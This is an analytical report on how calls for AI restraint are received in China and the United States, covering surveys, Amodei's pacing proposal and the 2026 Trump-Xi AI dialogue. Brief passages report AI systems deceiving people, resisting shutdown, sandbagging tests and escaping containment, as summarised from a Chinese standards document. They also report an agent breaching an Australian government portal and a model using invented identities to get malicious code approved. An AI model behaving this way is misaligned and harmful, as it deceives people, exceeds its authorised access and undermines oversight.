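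Anthropic has now slowed down a little. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026). These are real sacrifices for a company with close competitors. But METR had found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), and six weeks is a small part of the year or two that Amodei wants. He has asked for a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

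## How calls for AI restraint are heard in China and the United States

In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked AI companies to slow down and the United States to widen its lead over China. Chinese commentators concentrated on the second request, and Chinese state media attacked his plan. An earlier American appeal had asked only for a slowdown, and one Chinese state newspaper supported it. That appeal was an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

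### The pause letter in China

China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) argued that suspending work on giant AI systems was the only way to keep them from becoming uncontrollable. Its photo caption said that leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause.

A few experts from mainland China and Hong Kong signed the letter, and the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* gave some of their reasons. One hoped for a better system to coordinate development across big companies, though he did not agree with everything in the letter. Another thought people had only a couple of years to prepare and could not simply pray for a smarter AI to be compassionate. The founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 dismissed the idea of a pause.

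Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who signed the "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter, surveyed 566 people across China within a week of its publication. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023) reports that about a third supported a pause, slightly fewer opposed it, and 30 percent thought it would not work. A year later, Corvino and Li asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities a similar question. Their Jamestown Foundation article, *Survey* (2024), also gives American results for comparison.

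| Who answered | For a pause | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 566 people in China, April 2023 | 33% | 31% |
| 1,028 students at two elite Beijing universities, April 2024 | 35% | 43% |
| American adults, YouGov, 2023 | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| American adults, Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 51% | 25% |

Neither Chinese sample represents the Chinese public. The two samples also cannot show a trend, because they contain different kinds of people and only the first survey let respondents answer that a pause would be ineffective.

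Respondents who opposed the pause said that large models did more good than harm, that rules could be introduced as development continued, that nobody could really stop, or that the models were overrated. Suspicion of the United States does not appear among the reasons that Zeng's team published. Even among people working on large models, 46 percent of whom opposed the pause, 81 percent wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework for models used in public-facing services.

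The students' answers also suggest optimism more than distrust. Eighty percent expected AI to do more good than harm, and only 17 percent worried that it could eventually threaten the human race. Yet 61 percent doubted that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Corvino and Li warn that this answer matches the Chinese government's position. The students had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid, so some may have given the answer that seemed safest.

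### A warning with chip controls attached

In October 2022, five months before the pause letter, the United States limited sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. The letter itself did not ask for restrictions on China. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, describes how the Biden administration tried to delay Chinese frontier AI while promoting safe AI at home and looking for ways to address risks that both countries faced. Even if American officials sincerely believed in all of these aims, a Chinese official could see that the most burdensome measures fell on China and reasonably doubt how much the talk of common risk meant.

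After the chip restrictions began, more Chinese scholars regarded AI leadership as a tool of American hegemony, according to *Chinese Assessments of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Amodei's essay put both policies into one document. He repeated his call for chip controls and asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centers, as Stan reported. He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", in a passage quoted by People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). A reader could reasonably conclude that the plan is partly meant to keep China behind, because Amodei openly wanted that.

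Some Chinese critics also suspected a commercial motive. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, told the Global Times that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its valuation. Some Americans, including Karpf, made the same point. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in his own company.

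The suspicion becomes less reasonable when no American position could disprove it. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts told the Global Times that the executives who wanted to slow down and the officials who refused were both trying to contain China. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down. If both a pause and a refusal to pause count as containment, an American who is sincerely afraid of AI has no way to show it. Andrei Sakharov thought that Truman, likewise, could not have reassured Stalin by halting work on the hydrogen bomb.

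Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, offers an explanation for these misreadings. Political analysts in Beijing follow the same blogs and papers as Americans, but they look to company balance sheets and opinion polls for the real motive and expect to find a coordinated plan. They often miss the convictions and disagreements behind what they read. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang explained Amodei's case for democratic leadership to a Chinese acquaintance with years of experience around AI, who found it too simple to be the whole explanation.

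Chinese engineers are now making a similar argument about Anthropic. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in a September 2026 post that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as grave as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu expected AI to match his own programming skill within a year and hated what the race was doing to his profession. He kept working because he thought other companies would carry on without him, and that DeepSeek's free models might keep a few firms from controlling everything. The post went viral, and most online comments supported him. Liu's reasoning resembles the hybrid message from American companies, with Anthropic in place of the Chinese Communist Party.

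### What Chinese officials and scholars say about danger

China's official position combines warnings about AI with objections to American restrictions. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed using technological monopolies to obstruct other countries' AI development. In September 2026 the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and warned against drawing an "iron curtain" around AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the Foreign Ministry had responded to American calls for a slowdown by condemning "fear-mongering". Beijing may therefore accept restraints it helps to design but reject a slowdown proposed by American companies.

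Xi also talks about AI as a competition. Werbach quotes him urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in it. Like American officials, he tells some audiences that AI is dangerous and others that their country must excel at it.

Xi's warnings have become more specific. At the World AI Conference in 2026, he called for measures "to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, collects such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection favors hopeful ones. Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University publication, said this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. They were not sure he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals, which is what AI safety researchers usually fear.

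In September 2026 TC260, the body that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, wrote in a technical document that AI had shown a trend toward "recursive self-improvement" and might outpace human control. MIRI reports that the document also discussed models that deceive people, resist being shut down, hide their abilities in tests and escape containment. These are the dangers that worried Amodei. But Chinese officials may fear other things more. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in the same month China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. A government worried about its own survival has a reason to control AI, but that worry won't necessarily lead it to an agreement with Washington.

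Some Chinese scientists worried about loss of control before their government mentioned it. MIRI notes that Zeng signed both the pause letter and the 2023 statement on extinction. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* counts Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, the heads of leading state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, among the most vocal on safety. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University named loss of control over AI agents as a shared risk, alongside cyberattacks and biological risks.

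Other advisers disagree. On 2 December 2026 Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" and that regulation should make systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, presents his remarks as a response to OpenAI and Anthropic.

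#### Chinese criticism of the race

In the 2026 paper *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that describing AI as a race makes speed the priority, discourages countries from sharing information about dangers, and leads officials to interpret even precautions "as offensive or strategic moves". Xiao is especially worried about accidents. If an AI system malfunctions and damages something abroad, a distrustful government may think its rival attacked deliberately, and AI works so fast that there will be little time to find out what happened.

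Xiao also told the Global Times in September that Amodei wanted to protect his company's advantage by restricting Chinese access to American models. This seems to be an example of what the paper warns about, an expert treating a safety proposal as a strategic move. But Amodei's proposal did include strategic moves, so Xiao's reading had some basis. A proposal without chip controls would have been a fairer test of whether Xiao could take a precaution at face value.

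The state magazine Beijing Review published a related argument by Edemilson Paraná, *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026). He describes a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. American restrictions push China to become self-reliant, and Washington then sees China's progress as a reason for stronger restrictions. The cycle can escalate even if neither side wants it to. Paraná's column is not an official statement, and he accepts that the rivalry is real. He also gives China a part in the cycle, whereas most official Chinese criticism blames the United States.

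### The same suspicion in the United States

In 2023 some people outside China, including Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, said a pause in AI development would only benefit China. In *Halting AI*, an article for the Indian outlet Firstpost, Das (2023) accused Elon Musk and China of sharing an ulterior motive for supporting a pause. Critics thus treated the signatures of the few Chinese scientists who signed the letter calling for a pause as evidence against it.

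Schmidt's argument has a sound basis, because a country that is behind gains if the leader stops and it does not. It therefore has a reason to praise restraint whether or not it fears AI. But within weeks of the letter, China proposed requiring companies to submit AI services for a security assessment before offering them to the public. Fortune (2023) pointed out that China was imposing this limit on itself. This was weak evidence against Schmidt, because the rules covered public releases and did not stop companies from training more powerful models.

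American officials also suspect that China uses safety talks to obtain technology. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations says that Chinese officials see the talks as a way to catch up with the United States, and that the two governments' 2024 meeting showed this clearly. It also cites chip smuggling and "distillation", the training of one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. These practices give Americans a good reason not to reveal how their models work. Chinese negotiators may still care about preventing accidents, since a government can want both better technology and fewer disasters.

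Past talks did little to settle the question. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel wrote in 2026 that earlier efforts had turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broken down over unrelated issues. If Chinese delegates complain about chip controls at a safety meeting, Americans may conclude that they came only to get chips. But the delegates may believe that the controls are the best evidence of American intentions.

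The suspicion also affects Americans who call for caution at home. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China. His argument implies that any domestic slowdown benefits China, though he did not accuse anyone of working for Beijing. It would be a strong objection to a ban on American companies alone, but it is much weaker against a reciprocal limit, which would slow China too.

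### Countries far behind the leaders

Developing countries may fear that AI restraint will keep them at a disadvantage. Corvino and Li report that some observers see Western talk of AI doom as a preoccupation of rich countries, and possibly an attempt to hinder technological progress in the Global South. Two Chinese scholars cited by CSIS, Huang and Yao, expect generative AI to divide the world into "haves and have-nots". Critics have made the same complaint about nuclear arms control for decades, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their weapons but is meant to stop all others from acquiring them.

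The complaint is stronger against some kinds of restraint than others. A limit on the most powerful new models would bind a handful of American and Chinese companies, and could give other countries time to catch up. Chip controls, or a ban on releasing models for anyone to download, would hurt poorer countries more, since they rely on technology they can import or get for free. China has noticed this opportunity, and Zhou Bo, a Tsinghua researcher, told China Daily that its international AI cooperation focuses largely on the needs of the Global South, including open-source models and infrastructure. American campaigners who want wide support for a limit would therefore do better to aim it at the leading developers. However, the evidence that developing countries actually oppose restraint is weak, because most of it comes from foreign observers describing what those countries think.

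### What could make a call for restraint believable

Words alone reveal little about a sender's motives. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an American company is sincere when it calls for a slowdown. A speech leaves this estimate at 20 percent if a company that only wanted to hold China back would give the same speech. But suppose the company then delays its own next model. The official thinks that a sincere company would do this with a probability of 80 percent and an insincere one with a probability of 20 percent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the company is sincere becomes

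(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50 percent.

A request for chip controls has the opposite effect. If every insincere company would make the request but only half of sincere ones would, the request lowers the official's estimate that the company is sincere from 20 to 11 percent. If the company also makes the sacrifice, the estimate rises to 33 percent, assuming the official treats the two actions as independent evidence. A sacrifice can therefore make a hybrid message more believable, but the request for controls cancels much of the gain.

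Real evidence on **costly steps** is limited. In September the Global Times complained that the companies asking for a slowdown were speeding up in "computing power, new models, IPO preparations, and rule-making" (Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026)). By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks, which partly answers the complaint. But in the essay describing the delay, Amodei still wanted to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Gao spoke in Hong Kong two days later, too soon for his speech to be good evidence of whether the delay impressed anyone. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is a reason not to expect too much, since it was real but gave up little, and Soviet scientists did not believe it.

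Some Chinese experts have asked for limits that apply first to the leading country. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes their argument that if the United States were truly worried about frontier AI, it would strengthen its own rules before leading a discussion of everyone else's. They also think the United States seeks guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. The Baruch Plan would not have met their request, because it would have had the Soviet Union accept limits before the United States did.

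If the United States held back first, its call for restraint would be harder to dismiss as containment. But China might welcome the move only as a chance to catch up, so its approval would not prove that it intended to follow. Johnson and others would call the move a gift to Beijing. The United States could reduce this risk by holding back for a short, announced period, such as six weeks, and continuing only if China did the same, although outsiders would find it difficult to confirm Chinese restraint over that period.

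That is why verification matters more than sincerity. A government that can count its rival's largest training runs does not have to guess what its rival believes. The blog Continuations proposes keeping accounts of advanced chips, which pass through only a few points in the supply chain, and sending inspectors to data centers as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends them to nuclear sites. Export controls may make this harder because they encourage Chinese companies to smuggle chips and to build their own supply chain, which foreigners cannot easily monitor. Amodei's embedded evaluators are more intrusive than chip accounts, but so far they work inside American companies and do not report to Chinese officials.

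**Messengers from the listener's own side** have had some success in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's AI safety body, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s. Chinese participation in the Bletchley Park summit and the statement on extinction also helped. A warning that Chinese scientists have made for years is harder for Beijing to reject as an American trick. In Washington, though, the most prominent messengers are executives with products to sell. Being American was not enough for them to persuade President Trump, who answered their September appeal by writing that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026)).

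**Joint statements by scientists** let each government hear a warning from its own experts and show it that the other government has heard the same one. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought leading Chinese and Western researchers together five times. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself autonomously and helping to develop weapons. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao discussed deception by AI. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li argues that such meetings survived the political freeze of 2025 because private foundations paid for them and neither government had to approve an agreement.

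That independence also limits their influence. Li writes that in the United States, the researchers at these meetings mostly move in different professional circles from the experts who brief Congress on China. Washington turned toward deregulation in 2025 despite the red lines of 2024. In China the researchers are closer to the government, and TC260's 2026 document covers some of the same dangers as the dialogues. The overlap may reflect the researchers' influence, but the document also cites the AI industry's own reports of models misbehaving.

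Another difficulty is that Western scientists cannot be sure whether a Chinese co-author who is close to the government is giving an honest opinion or repeating an official one. They can look for cases where the two differ. For example, Zeng signed a call for a pause in 2023, but the Chinese government has never adopted a pause.

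## The US-China talks on superintelligence in 2026

While Chinese and American commentators questioned each other's motives, their governments began to discuss the dangers of AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They set up a dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting serious incidents. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean any kind of AI, so the talks may not be about AI far more capable than people.

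### From Beijing to Washington

During the Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing AI guardrails. He said they would draw up a protocol to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He added that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead.

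Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI between their governments, the first since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the Beijing summit had helped put AI into a "more pragmatic framework". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists saw an "uncertain promise" in the new channels.

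On 23 June Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead, greater than the safety problems or job losses that worried the public. He repeated that China was willing to talk because America led, and concluded that America had to keep leading. Guancha reported the speech to Chinese readers the next day in *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), accusing him in the headline of talking nonsense.

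In July, Chinese state media and commentators gave the opposite explanation. According to Asia Times, they thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. People on each side took the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. An official who believes this has a reason to keep racing, because a longer lead should bring more concessions.

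Two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent said that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "nothing else would matter" (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He met Chinese officials on the weekend of 19 and 20 September to prepare for the summit, and concentrated on creating the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams discussed AI as part of their trade consultations.

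At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries competed in AI but had more reason to cooperate, and that each should develop its strengths instead of guarding against the other. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that they should keep talking. This account comes from *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump had sounded less worried in public earlier that month, when he told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

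### Two versions of one agreement

The White House announced the results late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
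| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". If Xi did agree to this, his officials have mostly ignored it. *Urgent* (2026), the first report of the deal by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used "AI" throughout. In November, Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reported a speech in which Bessent had said "superintelligence", but replaced the word with "artificial intelligence".

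The difference in names hardly matters while the two governments are only exchanging views. It would matter more in a binding agreement, because a limit on "superintelligence" could apply either to almost every computer program that learns or to systems nobody has built yet.

A more immediate problem is deciding what counts as an "incident". Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, the US government could not warn China until the company had noticed the break-in and reported it.

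The channel is meant for the kind of accident that worries Xiao Qian, one that a rival might mistake for an attack. But a government that attacked on purpose could also use it to claim an accident. An alert would be more believable if it arrived before the victim noticed anything and included enough technical detail to stop the intruder. But those details might also reveal how the model works, which American officials do not want to share with China.

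### Bessent's speech

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a nonprofit that works for better ties between the two countries. He said the new dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up the direct channel for alerts.

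He then warned that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide. The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience that both countries would "gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation" (Sedensky, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*).

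### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Before the meeting, American officials said the talks would focus on carrying out an earlier trade agreement, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026).

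Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, and that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

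A dialogue between the two countries suited both leaders despite their apparent disagreement, because Xi was asking for coordination between two governments, while Trump was rejecting rules for everyone. They would disagree more about the shared international rules and technical standards that Xi also proposed in Shanghai in July.

#### Humans in military decisions

The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting is known only from Bessent. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part when militaries use AI to make decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) contains three versions of the promise, all from the same interview:

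- People should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version would require a person to approve each target that a drone selects. The third would let a commander order an attack and leave the drones to choose the targets. The official Chinese account of the meeting mentions Xi's general wish for human control but not military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding would also be hard to verify, because an inspector looking at a drone cannot see whether its software waits for a human decision.

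In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi extended this principle to other weapons.

BigGo Finance's unsigned summary, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reported a broader deal. Neither the official Chinese account nor Bessent's description of the meeting supports that claim, so the phrase "minimum guardrails" should not count as evidence of an agreement.

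#### Chips in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. In his interview after the summit, Bessent defended these limits. He also said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

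Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He was right that a country can require a human to approve an attack and still develop AI as fast as it likes. But China was suspicious of chip controls, so the timing may have made a more ambitious agreement harder to reach. The timing did not stop Xi from meeting Trump or spoil the welcome.

### One official, several audiences

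Bessent took part in both the AI talks and the trade talks, and he often spoke about winning. In his public remarks over six months, he combined the message of a common danger with that of a contest to be won.

| Date in 2026 | Audience | Common danger | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | CNBC | Non-state groups could misuse powerful models | Keeping the lead is "of utmost importance" |
| 23 June | Economic Club of New York | Safety worries matter less than China's progress | China getting ahead is the biggest risk |
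| Early September | Event held by the conservative outlet Breitbart | None in the reported remarks | There is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins |
| 10 November | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | Shared risks and misunderstandings | The two countries' interests will not always coincide |
| 20 November | CNBC | AI could take major military action without a human | America's lead is the best defense |

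Bessent stressed competition most to conservatives and business leaders, and common danger most to people who wanted better relations with China. His speech to that last group also came a week before he traveled to Shenzhen. News reports may have left out parts of what he told the other audiences, but Chinese officials could read all of these remarks. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), an account of the Breitbart event, appeared on an English-language site about Chinese technology within a day.

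Like the American company heads who want democracies to lead in AI, Bessent argued that a lead makes cooperation possible. The evidence for this is thin. China may have agreed to talks partly because it was behind, but it had held official AI talks with the Biden administration in 2024, and Xi had been calling for international cooperation on AI since 2023. On 28 September, the Chinese government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

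### Whether the dialogue met in November

Both September announcements use the word "next", which suggests that the two governments counted that month's consultations as the first exchange. It is unclear whether they held the second on time. On 10 November, Bessent said the United States had "begun" the dialogue, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), but Xinhua reported him as saying the two countries were still establishing it. He expected the Shenzhen meeting to move the dialogue forward. Neither the official Chinese account of that meeting nor the report of his interview afterward mentions a separate session.

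The two governments may have met without announcing it, or may have decided that the presidents' conversation was enough. China's commerce ministry did announce that the Board of Trade, which the two countries had created to negotiate tariff cuts, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Neither government has announced that the AI incident channel is working.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend (Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026)). Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone" among the themes. But Trump and Xi also have to settle the tariff cuts they left unfinished in Shenzhen, and their trade truce expires on 10 January, so AI may again get only a small part of the meeting.

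### What brought the two governments together

**The AI incidents of summer 2026** may help to explain what the talks produced, but not why they began, because the presidents agreed in May to hold them. The OpenAI agent reached the Australian portal in June. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. In May, Bessent spoke about outsiders misusing powerful models, but by September he was negotiating a way to report accidents with the models themselves. The change is only suggestive, because he may have wanted such a channel from the start.

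**Public alarm** grew in September after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ten days before the summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. But both governments had publicly rejected those fears. Trump called them a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese officials and state media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. Either leader could still have used an agreement to calm the public, since a dialogue did not require any company to change its plans.

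Trade gave both governments a reason to keep the relationship calm. AI came up in the same consultations as tariffs, and the September announcement also included Chinese purchases of American coal and the loan of two pandas, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). China could also hurt American industry. On 22 June it had restricted exports to ten American organizations, including two major rare-earth companies. But trade does not explain why the two sides chose an incident channel rather than another soybean purchase.

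The leaders' politics also favored modest agreements. With four meetings planned in one year, they needed something to announce at each. The United States had even planned the G20 summit as a backdrop for a meeting with Xi, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026). The consultant George Chen told Ng that both sides might pick easy subjects to show results and build trust. He meant farm trade and considered AI much harder, but promising to exchange views about AI is easy compared with agreeing to limit it.

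The public record of the 2026 talks does not show how much the warnings mattered. It contains only speeches, interviews and short official summaries, which do not reveal what advisers told Trump and Xi in private or whether either man changed his mind. Historians of Nixon's decision on biological weapons have better evidence, including the minutes and the memorandum in which Kissinger ranked the arguments.

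The timing also makes it hard to tell why an official became worried, because accidents, resignations and appeals from company heads all came within a few months. In the week of the September summit, OpenAI called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats, but Bessent was already negotiating one. Xi had warned about loss of control in July, before Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown. Trump's remark to Xi about the future of humanity could have expressed real concern or just been polite.

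### Common dangers, but no common pace

The two governments treated accidents, misunderstandings and misuse by terrorists as common dangers, and, if Bessent is right, weapons that act on their own as well. They did not treat the speed of AI development as one. Trump told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China had rejected American calls for a slowdown, and Xi did not propose one in any published account of the meetings.

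The United States and China agreed most easily where neither had to give up an advantage. A country that reports an accident can keep building AI at full speed, and reporting is in its own interest if its rival might otherwise retaliate. A limit on development would require both to give something up. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

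Nuclear diplomacy that week was just as cautious. EconoTimes reported that Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but made no new arms-control agreement.

The incident channel could still prevent a war that neither side wants. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because the groups could keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises.

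Making a race safer can also weaken the case for stopping it. In the stag-hunt example from the two-state model, a mutual race has a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 20 percent likely to do the same. Suppose alerts and shared testing methods reduce the chance of catastrophe to 20 percent and change nothing else. Each country's result in a mutual race improves from −25 to −20, but a government should now hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 40 percent likely to do the same. The talks would have to build enough trust to meet that higher threshold.

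Talk of competition did not block the modest agreements of 2026. Bessent said nothing else would matter if China won, and within two weeks he was negotiating the incident channel with Chinese officials. Competition did limit what the two sides were willing to discuss, since Trump cited it as his reason for resisting stricter rules. It is impossible to say whether it also prevented an agreement to slow down, because neither government is known to have proposed one.
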